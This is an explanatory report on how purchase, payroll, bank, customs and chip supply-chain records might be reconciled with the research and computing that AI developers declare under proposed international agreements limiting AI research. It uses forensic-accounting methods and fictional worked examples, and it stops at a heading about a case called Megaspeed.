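# Procurement, payroll and financial flows as cross-checks on declared AI research

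## What is being checked, and why financial records might help

Financial cross-checks on AI research compare what an AI developer tells inspectors about its research with the traces that research leaves in purchasing, payroll and bank records. Auditors, tax offices and sanctions investigators routinely make similar comparisons in other fields. For AI, these checks are still only an idea, and not a detailed one, because no international agreement restricts AI research today. Interest in them comes from proposals for such an agreement.

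### Why developers might have to declare their research

On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the first signatories included senior executives. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked only that the US government support international work on the technology and rules that would let governments "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research carried out by AI systems. They wanted a way to slow down to exist before it was needed. In September a group of state lawmakers went further, publishing a letter that urged the companies to agree on a joint pacing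 framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, responded to the employees with a report that split their letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace is a good response. IFP found empirical support for the first. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% performance improvement, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. IFP thought the other two claims rested more on qualitative argument, though it could not rule them out. It also objected that "pacing" could mean almost anything, and defined it conditionally. Policymakers would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a developer crossed one, incentives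 would lead it to move computing power and staff out of those activities, either towards wider use of existing AI or towards research that makes further automation safer. An inspector would have to confirm that these resources had moved, which is something accounts are designed to record.

A much stricter scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would hold off AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will for it does not exist. Article VIII restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways of spreading training over unmonitored sites, and advances in the design or manufacture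 of AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains unrestricted. A technical body would sort the restricted work into a controlled part, which continues under monitoring, and a prohibited part. Another clause bars states from funding or procuring prohibited research, so a payment could itself be a breach as well as evidence of one.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses "restricted research" to mean only banned work and leaves open where the boundary should be. The term has the same meaning below. The open boundary limits how useful financial evidence can be. Financial records can show how much work a developer did, but seldom what kind. For example, an invoice for computing time looks the same whether the buyer trained a model to read X-rays or tested a new method for training general-purpose systems.

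Any such rule needs a declaration, a formal statement in which a developer tells inspectors about its equipment, staff and research activities. An inspector here is anyone with authority to check a declaration, whether from a government, an international body or an appointed audit firm. The declarations in the draft treaty, for example, mainly cover accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI computation, such as Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. Within 120 days each state would submit a register of every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, giving location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and it would update the register at least every 90 days. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so inspectors can use it to express a mix of chips as a single number. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would also report in advance any training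 run above 10²² arithmetic operations, which sixteen H100s reach in about a week, and would prohibit runs above 10²⁴. Scher expects an agreement to also require the organisations most likely to do restricted research, especially today's AI companies, to declare themselves and accept monitoring.

### What AI research uses up

Developers use accelerators for four main purposes: training new models, running experiments, serving customers, and internal inference. Experiments test ideas for better models and training methods, often on far fewer accelerators than training uses. Inference means running a trained model, which developers do both to serve customers and, in internal inference, for their own staff and research.

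When a model thinks through research ideas or writes the code for an experiment, the accelerators running it are doing research, but to an outsider this internal inference looks like any other inference. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could obviously advance AI much in this way. Evidence that IFP collected a year later makes that judgement hard to maintain, and Scher now counts unmonitored inference, alongside experiments, among the main uses of a secret data centre. An inspector therefore has to account for all four uses. A convenient unit is the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator available for one hour, whether or not it is busy.

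Research consumes more than accelerators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the main inputs by how specialised each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. The first two columns of ratings below come from that paper. The last column, added here, lists who, other than the developer, would normally hold a record.

| Input | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint | Who else holds a record |
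|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Relatively | Relatively large | Vendor, customs office, cloud provider |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large | Utility or power producer |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium | Tax office, bank |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small | Data supplier, if there was one |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small | Usually nobody |

Baker and colleagues conclude that inspectors can account for computing with less intrusion than for anything else on the list. Money is not on that list, and it would score badly on both properties because it can buy anything and takes up no space. Its advantage is that the payee also records each payment. How a developer divides its spending is also evidence. The capital share is the percentage of all research and development spending that goes to computing. If AI systems take over work from staff, that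 share should rise, and payroll should become a poorer guide to how much research is going on.

### Two kinds of mismatch

In accounting, reconciliation means comparing two records of the same thing and trying to explain every difference. Any difference left unexplained is the residual, and it can go in either direction.

Spending that matches no declared activity suggests that the developer left something out. For example, a cloud provider might bill for 12,000 accelerators when the declaration lists 10,000. The developer may have reserved the other 2,000 without using them, paid in advance for next year, or resold the time. If none of these explanations is correct, someone used them for work that the declaration omits.

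Declared activity with no spending behind it is less obviously suspicious than unexplained spending, but an inspector who ignored it would be easy to fool, because a developer could declare some harmless activity against every dollar it spent. Suppose a developer declares that 8,000 accelerators were used all year to serve customers, but its customers' payments would cover only a quarter of that use. Free users may explain the difference. An affiliated company or an investor that paid in computing time may also explain it, in which case the spending is recorded in books the inspector has not yet seen. But the developer may instead have overstated its customer work to hide hours used for restricted research.

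How auditors run such tests on real ledgers is a separate subject. Tests in both directions need a record that the developer did not write.

### Correctness, completeness and other people's records

Nuclear inspectors check whether a declaration is correct (what it contains is true) and complete (nothing is missing). Baker and colleagues took this distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and divided it further for AI. In their version, an inspector has to establish that declared uses of computing are what the developer claims, that those uses obey the rules, that no undeclared work runs on declared accelerators, and that no undeclared accelerators exist.

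Financial records help with some of these four tasks much more than others. They are most useful for finding undeclared accelerators, because those have a seller and a power supplier. They help somewhat in checking declared uses, especially customer service, which ought to bring in revenue. They are weak at detecting undeclared work on declared accelerators, since an accelerator that a developer already owns costs much the same whatever runs on it. They are close to useless for checking whether a declared use obeys the rules. Baker and colleagues point out that someone planning a violation will choose whichever task gives the lowest chance of detection, so the whole regime is about as strong as its weakest part. On that reasoning, financial checks could support a verification regime but could not serve as one on their own.

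Financial records nonetheless offer a particular advantage in checking completeness. An inspector can test correctness by picking an entry in the declaration and going to look, but nothing in a list shows what its author left off. To find omissions, the inspector needs a second list that someone else drew up for other reasons. Counterparty records, which are kept by the other side of a transaction, such as a vendor, bank, utility or tax office, can serve this purpose. A developer can rewrite its own ledger in an evening, but the vendor's copy of the same sale is also reflected in the vendor's revenue, probably in its tax return, and in a bank's payment log. A forger would have to change all of these consistently, and each extra person involved might report the forgery.

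Scher and colleagues propose that authorities collect several years of sales records from accelerator manufacturers and distributors and cross-reference them with declared clusters. They rate this method very useful to a state's own authorities for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, and somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or 16. Their ratings do not include electricity monitoring for clusters below 10,000.

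A counterparty's records are an independent check only to the extent that the counterparty is independent of the party being inspected. Baker and colleagues design for the case in which a government coordinates accelerator makers, cloud providers and users against the inspector, and there the counterparties' records may be as false as the declaration. Scher distinguishes three possible violators: a covert state project, an established and generally law-abiding company, and rogue researchers with few resources. Supplier records should work best against the company, which has many suppliers with their own reasons to keep honest accounts. They are less useful against a state but may still help, since Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought their accelerators through traceable channels at some point.

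### Where the idea stands

The literature on verifying AI agreements has mostly mentioned financial records as one item in a list of methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) included energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence among ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres. It suggested that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare the results with customs data. Its precedent for this is the suspicious-activity reports that US banks file with the Treasury, one of which led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. Its precedent for energy monitoring is closer to a true cross-check: economists compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that officials had exaggerated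 the growth. Wasil and colleagues also listed ways to evade detection, including shell companies, older or locally made accelerators, and a data centre inside a power plant.

Baker and colleagues discussed "financial audits" in two sentences, suggesting that inspectors could check whether an organisation's cash flows add up and that whistleblower programmes would make forged documents harder to sustain. They listed financial audits among 15 supplementary methods, which they considered either too narrow to complete any of the four tasks or clearly possible to circumvent. A neighbouring entry, the "sanity check", is similar. For example, a major AI company's claim to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would raise questions.

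Scher turned from training runs to research itself and catalogued 28 mechanisms. One would require high-risk organisations to keep an auditable record of their activities and hand over parts of it on request. Scher gives meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads as examples, but does not mention financial accounts. Scher considers this method easier to accept than resident auditors but weaker as evidence. Scher mentions financial intelligence on accelerator rentals and hiring in one sentence, under intelligence gathering. IFP makes 23 recommendations, several of them on new verification technology. The closest to a financial check is that the US export-control agency should keep track of sales of American chips.

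These surveys contain no fuller proposal for checking declared AI research against financial records. The closest model is compute accounting, a method for data centres described in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The operator keeps a registry of what its accelerators did. Inspectors verify the entries, in part by re-running some of the declared work, and the operator then tries to show that too few accelerator-hours remain unverified for a violation. In principle, the same subtraction of verified activity from the total could be done with invoices, power bills and payrolls, but anyone who tried it would have to borrow methods from forensic accounting and sanctions work and find out how well they carry over.

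### A fictional developer and its declaration

This example of the subtraction uses a fictional developer and invented figures. The developer declares 100,000 identical accelerators for one year. It owns 40,000 of them and rents 60,000 from cloud providers. A year has 8,760 hours, so the declaration covers 876 million accelerator-hours, with 350.4 million on the developer's own machines and 525.6 million on rented ones. The declaration also lists the developer's staff and divides the hours among training, experiments, customers and internal inference.

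The two parts of the fleet leave different records. The 40,000 should appear in a vendor's sales records, in customs entries if they crossed a border, and in the electricity bills for the buildings that house them. The 60,000 should appear in cloud invoices, while their electricity appears on the provider's bills instead of the developer's.

For a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, a 1% discrepancy between these records could hide about thirty training runs a year at 10²⁴ operations, the size above which the draft treaty bans training. If each accelerator counts as one H100-equivalent, the discrepancy is 8.76 million accelerator-hours, or 1,000 accelerators running all year. By the draft treaty's arithmetic, 1,000 H100s need about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. Many experiments need far less computing than that.

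## How forensic accountants test spending against declared activity

A company's finance staff look for discrepancies between records every day, outside auditors do so every year, and tax examiners have special methods for taxpayers whose books they do not trust. None of them developed these methods for AI research, so the AI examples in this section only illustrate how the methods might apply to it.

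### Matching orders, deliveries and invoices

Before a company pays a supplier, its staff normally compare three documents. The purchase order shows what the company ordered and at what price, the delivery record shows what arrived, and the invoice shows what the supplier is charging for. Accountants call this the three-way match. It is a useful control because different people produce the documents. Buyers write the order, warehouse staff sign for the delivery, and the supplier issues the invoice.

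Suppose the fictional developer ordered and was invoiced for 10,000 accelerators, but its warehouse signed for only 8,000. The other 2,000 may still be in transit, or they may have gone straight to a building that the declaration does not list. The finance department would mainly want to know whether to pay, but an inspector would want the delivery address, which the carrier should also have on file. Rented accelerators are not delivered to the developer, so an inspector would need the cloud provider's usage log instead.

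Forged paperwork can defeat the match, and forgery is common in occupational fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest edition of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' biennial *Report to the Nations*, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Fraud examiners investigated these cases between January 2024 and September 2025. Perpetrators created false paper documents in 39% of the cases and altered genuine ones in 33%. Only 11% involved no concealment. Billing schemes, in which someone gets the employer to pay a false or inflated invoice, appeared in 21% of cases and ran for a median of 14 months.

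In those cases the company was the victim. A developer hiding research would itself be deceiving the inspector, so the inspector would need the supplier's copies of the documents.

### Asking the bank or vendor directly

In a procedure called confirmation, an auditor checks a company's balances or transactions by writing to its bank, customers or vendors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of listed companies, sets the rules in *AS 2310*. The international counterpart is ISA 505. The auditor chooses which items to check and receives the replies without the company handling them. If a reply goes to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the sender to send it again, this time directly to the auditor. A reply from an unexpected address, or one without a signature, may mean that someone has intercepted the request. Auditors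 may use an electronic service to carry the messages, but not if the company could override the service's controls.

The wording of a confirmation request affects how strong the evidence is. A negative request asks the other party to reply only if it disagrees with the stated amount, so silence may mean agreement or an unopened letter, and the PCAOB does not accept such requests as sufficient evidence on their own. A positive request asks for a reply in either case. The auditor can also leave the amount blank for the other party to fill in. This may give better evidence because the other party can't simply approve the company's figure, but it takes more effort and fewer people may answer. An inspector could send a cloud provider a blank form asking how many accelerators the developer rented each month and under which account names.

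Auditors can confirm the terms of a deal as well as its amount. The PCAOB's examples include undisclosed side agreements and "bill and hold" sales, in which the seller issues an invoice but temporarily keeps the goods. If an accelerator vendor billed a developer for chips but kept them in storage, the chips might not appear on anyone's list of installed equipment.

The PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable outsider "generally more reliable" than a company's own records, but that is a professional judgement with no error rate attached. Auditors also have to consider whether the outsider has a reason to mislead them, and an inspector would have to do the same for any cloud provider that had invested in the developer. Auditors can also be deceived by forged confirmations. Before the Italian dairy group Parmalat collapsed in 2003, its auditors accepted a forged bank letter confirming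 almost €4 billion that did not exist. The PCAOB (2023) rewrote its standard partly because business communication had changed so much since the original. Under any standard, an inspector can write only to vendors and banks whose involvement is known or suspected, which is the method's main limitation for checking declared AI research.

### Estimating what a total should be

Auditors can also test a total without looking at the transactions behind it. For example, CPA Practice Advisor (2024) describes how an auditor can multiply a company's debt by the interest rates in force during the year and compare the result with the interest expense in its accounts. Auditors call this an analytical procedure. The governing US text, the PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, now carries the number AS 2305, and ISA 520 is the international counterpart. The test has this form:

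*Investigate if |recorded amount − expected amount| > tolerated difference*

The auditor uses a plausible and fairly stable relationship, such as the one between total salaries and the number of staff, to estimate what the recorded amount should be. The estimate should rest on reliable data, and data are more reliable if they come from outside the company or from staff who are not responsible for the figure being tested. The auditor then decides how far the recorded amount may differ from the estimate, allowing for the possibility that several small errors add up to a large one. If the difference is larger than that, the auditor asks management to explain it and checks the explanation against other evidence.

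Monthly comparisons usually reveal more discrepancies than annual ones. Suppose the fictional developer declares that it rented 60,000 accelerators throughout the year, but its cloud providers supplied 72,000 in two of the months and 57,600 in the other ten. The average is exactly 60,000, so an annual comparison would show no difference, although the declaration was wrong in every month. A monthly comparison would show 12,000 extra accelerators in two months, and the inspector could ask what they were used for.

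Managers can adjust the accounts until the expected relationships hold, so the PCAOB considers analytical procedures alone "not well suited to detecting fraud". In 2024 its then chair, Erica Williams, complained that auditors did not always make their expectations precise enough. Another mistake is to build the expectation from the company's own figure, which guarantees agreement. An inspector would make this mistake by checking a developer's internal logs against an estimate of its computing derived from those same logs.

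The PCAOB (2024) proposed an explicit ban on this practice, which it called circular auditing. The ban never took effect. New leaders dropped nearly all of the board's pending projects in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026), and the board's list of current projects, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, includes no replacement. The international standard may change sooner, since a revision is out for consultation, as the Center for Audit Quality (2026) reported. The drafters of an AI agreement could write the ban into their own rules without waiting for the US or international standards to change.

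### When the examiner does not trust the books

When a taxpayer's books are missing, incomplete or false, tax examiners can estimate income indirectly from what the taxpayer spent, owned or produced. The US Internal Revenue Manual describes the methods in two chapters, *Examination of Income* (2025) for civil examiners and *Methods of Proof* (2024) for criminal investigators. Three of these methods could be useful to an AI inspector.

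In a source and application of funds analysis, the examiner compares all the money a taxpayer is known to have used in a year with all the money known to have come in.

*Unreported income = applications of funds − known sources of funds*

Applications of funds are purchases, expenses, debt repayments and increases in bank balances. Sources are reported income, nontaxable receipts such as gifts, new loans and decreases in bank balances. Depreciation also counts as a source because it lowers reported income without using cash. The US Supreme Court accepted the reasoning behind comparing the two in 1943, in the case of a gambling operator whose personal spending exceeded his income and declared savings.

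In the net worth method, the examiner compares what the taxpayer owned, minus debts, at the beginning and end of a period. Money spent on things like food or holidays leaves no asset behind, so the examiner adds it to the change in net worth.

*Unreported taxable income = increase in net worth + nondeductible spending − nontaxable receipts − deductions and exemptions − reported taxable income*

The hardest part is establishing the opening net worth. If an investigator overlooks $50,000 in banknotes at the start, the calculated increase in net worth will be $50,000 too high. Taxpayers often claim that they had such cash, so examiners try to get them to commit to a figure in the first interview. In one case an investigator contacted 47 banks, 71 brokerage firms and 13 lenders to establish the opening position. The Supreme Court approved the method in *Holland v. United States* (1954) but called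 it "so fraught with danger for the innocent" that courts must examine its use closely. The government must establish the opening net worth with reasonable certainty, rule out reasonable innocent explanations, and show that the increase came from taxable income.

A count of accelerators would have the same problem with its opening balance. If a developer hid 5,000 accelerators before its first declaration, its later purchases and disposals could still balance every year. An inspector would need an independent estimate of the opening stock, which is a good reason to collect several years of vendors' sales records, as Scher and colleagues propose.

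**Unit and volume.** The examiner finds out how many units a business handled, often from someone else's records, and multiplies by the price.

*Omitted sales = units × price per unit − reported sales*

In an IRS example, a manufacturer made 92 machines and sold them for $1,100 each on average. Its sales should have been $101,200, but it reported $93,500, so it had left out $7,700. Courts have let the IRS estimate a pizzeria's income from the number of crusts it could make from 100 pounds of flour, and a tavern's from the amount of liquor in each drink, with an allowance for spillage. Funeral directors report every burial to the local authority, which gives examiners a count. For AI, examiners could get the count from a cloud provider's record of accelerator-hours and the price from the contract.

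All three methods rely on circumstantial evidence, and US law lets IRS examiners use them only when there is already a reasonable indication that the taxpayer has unreported income. To find such indications, examiners run simpler checks in most audits, including an analysis of bank accounts for individuals with a business. Investigators also have to follow up any innocent explanation that they can reasonably verify. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement, with routine reconciliations for every developer and a full reconstruction of the accounts only after a routine check finds something unexplained.

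### Looking for what is missing

Sampling is a good way to test whether the debts in a ledger are correct. If 300 randomly chosen entries all prove genuine, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are false. It is harder to test whether the ledger is complete, because a debt that the company never recorded cannot appear in a sample of any size.

Auditors deal with the problem by starting outside the ledger and working back to it. Their main test of this kind is the search for unrecorded liabilities, meaning money the company owes but has not entered in its accounts. They check whether any bills paid in the weeks after year-end belonged to the year before. They also look for deliveries with no matching invoice and compare suppliers' statements with the ledger. They may ask regular suppliers to confirm their accounts even when the ledger shows that the company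 owes them nothing.

The search works because suppliers want to be paid. Suppose the fictional developer took delivery of 5,000 accelerators in December, left them out of its declaration and paid for them in February. That payment would lead an inspector back to the delivery. If an investor or a government agency paid the vendor instead, the developer's bank statements would not show the payment, and the inspector would have to learn of the sale from the vendor.

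Analytical procedures can also reveal omissions. An auditor who suspects a shop of leaving out sales can use its floor area to estimate what it should have sold. Similarly, an inspector might estimate how many accelerators a developer needed for the services it sold and compare the estimate with the number it declared. The test would be rough because efficiency varies widely between models and improves quickly.

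### A worked example: one year of cash

The fictional developer's cash movements can show how several of these methods fit together. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Sources of cash | $ million | Known uses of cash | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments from customers | 1,500 | Computing (rental, equipment, power) | 2,600 |
| Sale of new shares | 2,000 | Staff | 1,100 |
| New loans | 500 | Data, offices and other costs | 400 |
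| Fall in bank balances | 600 | Loan repayments | 200 |
| **Total** | **4,600** | **Total** | **4,300** |

The developer had $4,600 million available and can show where $4,300 million went, so $300 million is unexplained. A tax examiner usually looks for spending that exceeds known income, which suggests hidden income. An inspector would be interested in both imbalances, because excess spending would suggest an undisclosed source of funding, while missing money might have paid for undeclared research.

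At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $300 million would buy 9,600 of them, without the buildings and power to run them. Before drawing any conclusion from that, an examiner would ask:

- Are the opening and closing balances right? The banks can confirm them, and may also know of accounts that the developer did not list.
- Who received the money? The examiner would ask for every payment from every account, group the payments by recipient, and look for recipients that are missing from the developer's list of suppliers.
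- Which year does each payment belong to?
- Who owns each unfamiliar recipient, and what did it supply in return?

Suppose the bank records show three large payments that the table left out. The first is a $160 million deposit to a cloud provider for next year's capacity, which the provider confirms. The second is $90 million to a foreign subsidiary, and the examiner would need the subsidiary's accounts to see what the money paid for. The third is $50 million to a consultancy for "technical services". If nobody can show what the consultancy did, that payment is the residual. It would buy 1,600 H100s, which could reach the draft treaty's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about a week, by the treaty's own arithmetic. The money may have paid for something entirely different, but the examiner now has a particular company to investigate.

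The test detects only money with no declared use. If the developer had falsely entered the $50 million under "Computing", the table would have balanced and the test would have missed it. To find the false entry, the examiner would have to confirm the individual payments under "Computing" with the suppliers.

### How investigators actually discover fraud

Tips first revealed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE sample. Internal audit, the next most common method, detected 15%, management review 13%, document examination and account reconciliation about 5% each, and external audit about 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

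These percentages cover only frauds that were discovered and that an ACFE member chose to submit, so they do not show how likely each method is to catch a fraud. External auditors also have fewer chances to notice fraud because they spend much less time inside a company than its own staff do. When accounting checks work, they may work sooner. Frauds found through account reconciliation had lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 12 months for tips and 18 months for external audits, although reconciliation may catch the kinds of fraud that are easier to find.

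The most relevant cases for AI are probably frauds by senior people. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. Senior people can override controls and tell others what to record, as could managers who wanted to hide a research programme. But these managers would need help from engineers, buyers and finance staff, any of whom could report them. The ACFE data therefore support Baker and colleagues' suggestion to combine financial audits with whistleblower programmes. An inspector can use a tip to choose which payments to examine, and the payment records can help to show whether the tip is true.

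### What counts as an error

An AI inspector could not rely only on the audits that large companies already have, because those are designed to find material misstatements, meaning errors or omissions large or important enough to influence a reasonable investor. To set a threshold for what is material, auditors usually start with a percentage of profit, revenue or spending and adjust it for the circumstances. If the fictional developer's auditor chose 1% of its $4,300 million in known spending, the threshold would be $43 million. That would buy almost 1,400 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in about nine days. Spending on enough computing to break the draft treaty could therefore be too small to count as material. An agreement would need its own threshold, based on how much computing a violation requires.

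With a lower threshold, auditors would still be looking for misstatements rather than restricted research. The PCAOB is considering changes to its fraud standard, but that project also concerns deliberate acts that cause material misstatements in financial statements. Spending on restricted research need not cause any misstatement. If a developer spends $100 million on a forbidden experiment and records it as research and development, the entry is accurate, and its auditor would have no reason to object.

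## Accelerator purchases and the tracing of restricted hardware

By the time an accelerator is running in a data centre, several companies and at least one government office usually have records of it. Export-control investigators already use these records to look for chips smuggled to China in breach of US law. Their cases are the best available evidence of how purchase records might expose a false declaration. The difference is that an AI inspector would be looking for chips missing from a declared list, rather than chips in the wrong country.

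### From the factory to the rack

Suppose one of the 40,000 accelerators that the fictional developer declares as its own is an Nvidia H100. Nvidia designed it, and a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) printed the processor on a silicon wafer with room for about 60. A packaging company joined the processor to its memory and tested the result. A server maker installed it in a machine with seven others. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server builders and cloud providers, so its invoice may not name the company that ends up using them. A freight company carried the server, customs officers cleared it, and technicians put it in a rack, entered it in the developer's asset register (its list of equipment) and registered the warranty.

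The table lists the records these steps normally leave. The last column gives a second record an inspector could compare with each one.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers finished | Foundry | Packaging company's deliveries received |
| Packaging and testing | Units that passed | Packaging company | Designer's sales and stock |
| First sale | Invoice with model, quantity and serial numbers | Chip designer | Server maker's build records |
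| Server assembly | Build record linking each accelerator to a server | Server maker | Reseller's invoices |
| Resale | Invoice and end-user statement | Distributor or reseller | Buyer's purchase ledger |
| Shipping | Waybill and packing list | Carrier or freight forwarder | Delivery address on the invoice |
| Border crossing | Export and import declarations | Two customs offices | Each other |
| Installation | Asset register | Developer or data-centre operator | Serial numbers on vendors' invoices |
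| Service | Warranty registration and repair log | Server maker or designer | Asset register |

The buyer's staff already make one of these comparisons in the three-way match. The others involve more than one company, and nobody routinely makes them for the whole chain.

Comparing serial numbers is a much stronger check than comparing totals, which can agree by accident or because someone adjusted one of them. Two lists of serial numbers agree only if they cover the same machines. Nvidia's data-centre accelerators also store an identifier that management software can read, so an inspector need not rely on the label.

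Freight companies and customs brokers often copy quantities from the seller's invoice, so their paperwork can match the invoice even when the invoice is false. Weight is better evidence because the carrier usually measures it, and a server with eight H100s weighs around 130 kg. Tariff codes group AI servers with ordinary computers, so analysts using customs data have to pick out the AI servers by price, weight or product description.

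Records from the start of the chain could support a different kind of check. Only a few foundries and packaging companies can make advanced accelerators, so an inspector with access to all of them could count almost the whole world's output and subtract:

*Accelerators with no known owner = units packaged − units scrapped − units in vendors' stock − units delivered to declared owners*

A remainder would show that somebody holds undeclared accelerators, but not who. The wafer count alone would be too rough to calculate the remainder, because the share of working chips on a wafer varies, but the count of packaged units should be close to exact.

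Lenders and insurers may also hold useful lists of a developer's accelerators. A bank that accepts accelerators as security for a loan wants to know which ones it could seize, and an insurer wants to know what is in the building. The developer has a reason to give both a full list, because it can't borrow against a machine it leaves out or claim insurance on it.

### Switches, cooling and floor space

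Accelerators need other equipment, and some of it is specialised enough to count. When thousands of accelerators train one model, they exchange data constantly over a fast network. In a common design each accelerator has its own connection, the switches have 64 ports each, and there is enough capacity for every accelerator to communicate at full speed. The number of switches then follows from the number of accelerators, *N*:

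*Up to 2,048 accelerators: switches = 3N ÷ 64*

*From there up to 65,536 accelerators: switches = 5N ÷ 64*

If the developer ran its 40,000 accelerators as one such cluster, it would need 3,125 switches. If it also hid 500 accelerators in another building, on their own network, those would need 24 more switches. That is less than 1% of the total, and the inspector could easily mistake them for spares. The switch vendor's delivery addresses would be more revealing than its totals, because they would show 24 fast switches going to a building that the declaration does not mention.

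This check does not work for small clusters. Sixteen H100s, the number at which the draft treaty starts to require registration, fit in two servers that need hardly any networking equipment. Many experiments use fewer chips. The ratios also depend on the design, so the inspector would have to know which design the developer used.

A buyer's cooling equipment, transformers and floor space give a coarser check on its server purchases. They have many other uses, but a buyer with no cooling, power or space cannot be running the servers it has bought. Investigators have used this mismatch in two of the largest cases so far, one involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and the other involving servers from the US manufacturer Super Micro.

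### How investigators trace dual-use goods

Governments restrict exports of many dual-use goods, which are civilian goods that also have military uses. Investigators have developed several ways to trace these goods after a sale.

Investigators often trace restricted hardware from recovered goods. They note the serial numbers and batch codes on the parts of a drone or missile, then send each manufacturer a trace request asking who bought them. The manufacturer names a distributor, the distributor names its customer, and so on until someone cannot or will not say where the goods went. UN inspectors in Iraq before 2003 likewise used foreign suppliers' records to check what the government had bought. An AI inspector would usually have to start from the vendor's list and trace forwards to the hardware, because no one can read the serial number on a hidden accelerator.

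Investigators also compare trade statistics from both ends of a route. If one country reports exporting $100 million of servers and its partner reports importing $60 million, some of the servers may have gone elsewhere. The figures can also differ for many innocent reasons. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values usually don't. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and a country may count goods that only pass through its ports.

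In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer to see whether the goods are there and how they are being used. Vendors sometimes make similar visits. A Chinese broker told reporters that one order of about $120 million was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff. These checks are valuable because they don't rely on paperwork alone, but people have deceived inspectors during physical counts, so an inspector should not treat a successful count as proof.

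US banks file suspicious-activity reports on payments with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Since 2022, FinCEN has issued joint notices with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. The notices describe signs of evasion, such as a shell company that moves money through countries with no obvious part in the deal. The agencies also ask banks to include a set key term so that investigators can find the relevant reports. Individual reports are confidential by law, so outsiders cannot tell how often they have led to smuggled accelerators.

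### Red flags and the newest US rules

On 13 May 2025, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which gives sellers of AI hardware 11 red flags and seven actions to take before a sale. Several red flags concern the customer's history, such as having received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US restrictions began, or a sharp rise in orders afterwards. Others concern the destination, such as a residential address for a large order, an unknown installation site, or a delivery company named as the final recipient.

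Of the red flags for sellers, the most useful to an AI inspector is a data centre that does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers it has ordered. BIS advises sellers to get this confirmation in writing and recommends site visits or checks by independent auditors. It also advises them to find out whether a data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of such equipment, because larger sites merit additional scrutiny.

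The guidance relies on sellers to ask questions and on buyers to answer honestly. Even a false answer gives investigators a signed statement to compare with later records. BIS did not publish estimates of how many diversions each red flag would catch or how many honest customers it would delay.

US rules became stricter on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Both the licence applications and the reports give a government a record of the sale, which the previous arrangements often did not.

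The rule also requires a licence, whatever the destination country, if the exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is nearly 50 times the size at which the draft treaty would require a cluster to register, so records designed for the export rule would miss many of the clusters that the treaty covers.

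Another provision, which affects the first two rows of the table, gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled if its designer is not on an approved list. They therefore have a stronger reason to establish who their customers are. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the details.

Importing countries have also started to keep records. In March 2025, Malaysia's government was reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips through the country after pressure from Washington (Lim, 2025, *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*). Such tracking gives investigators a second set of records to compare with the exporters'.

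### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

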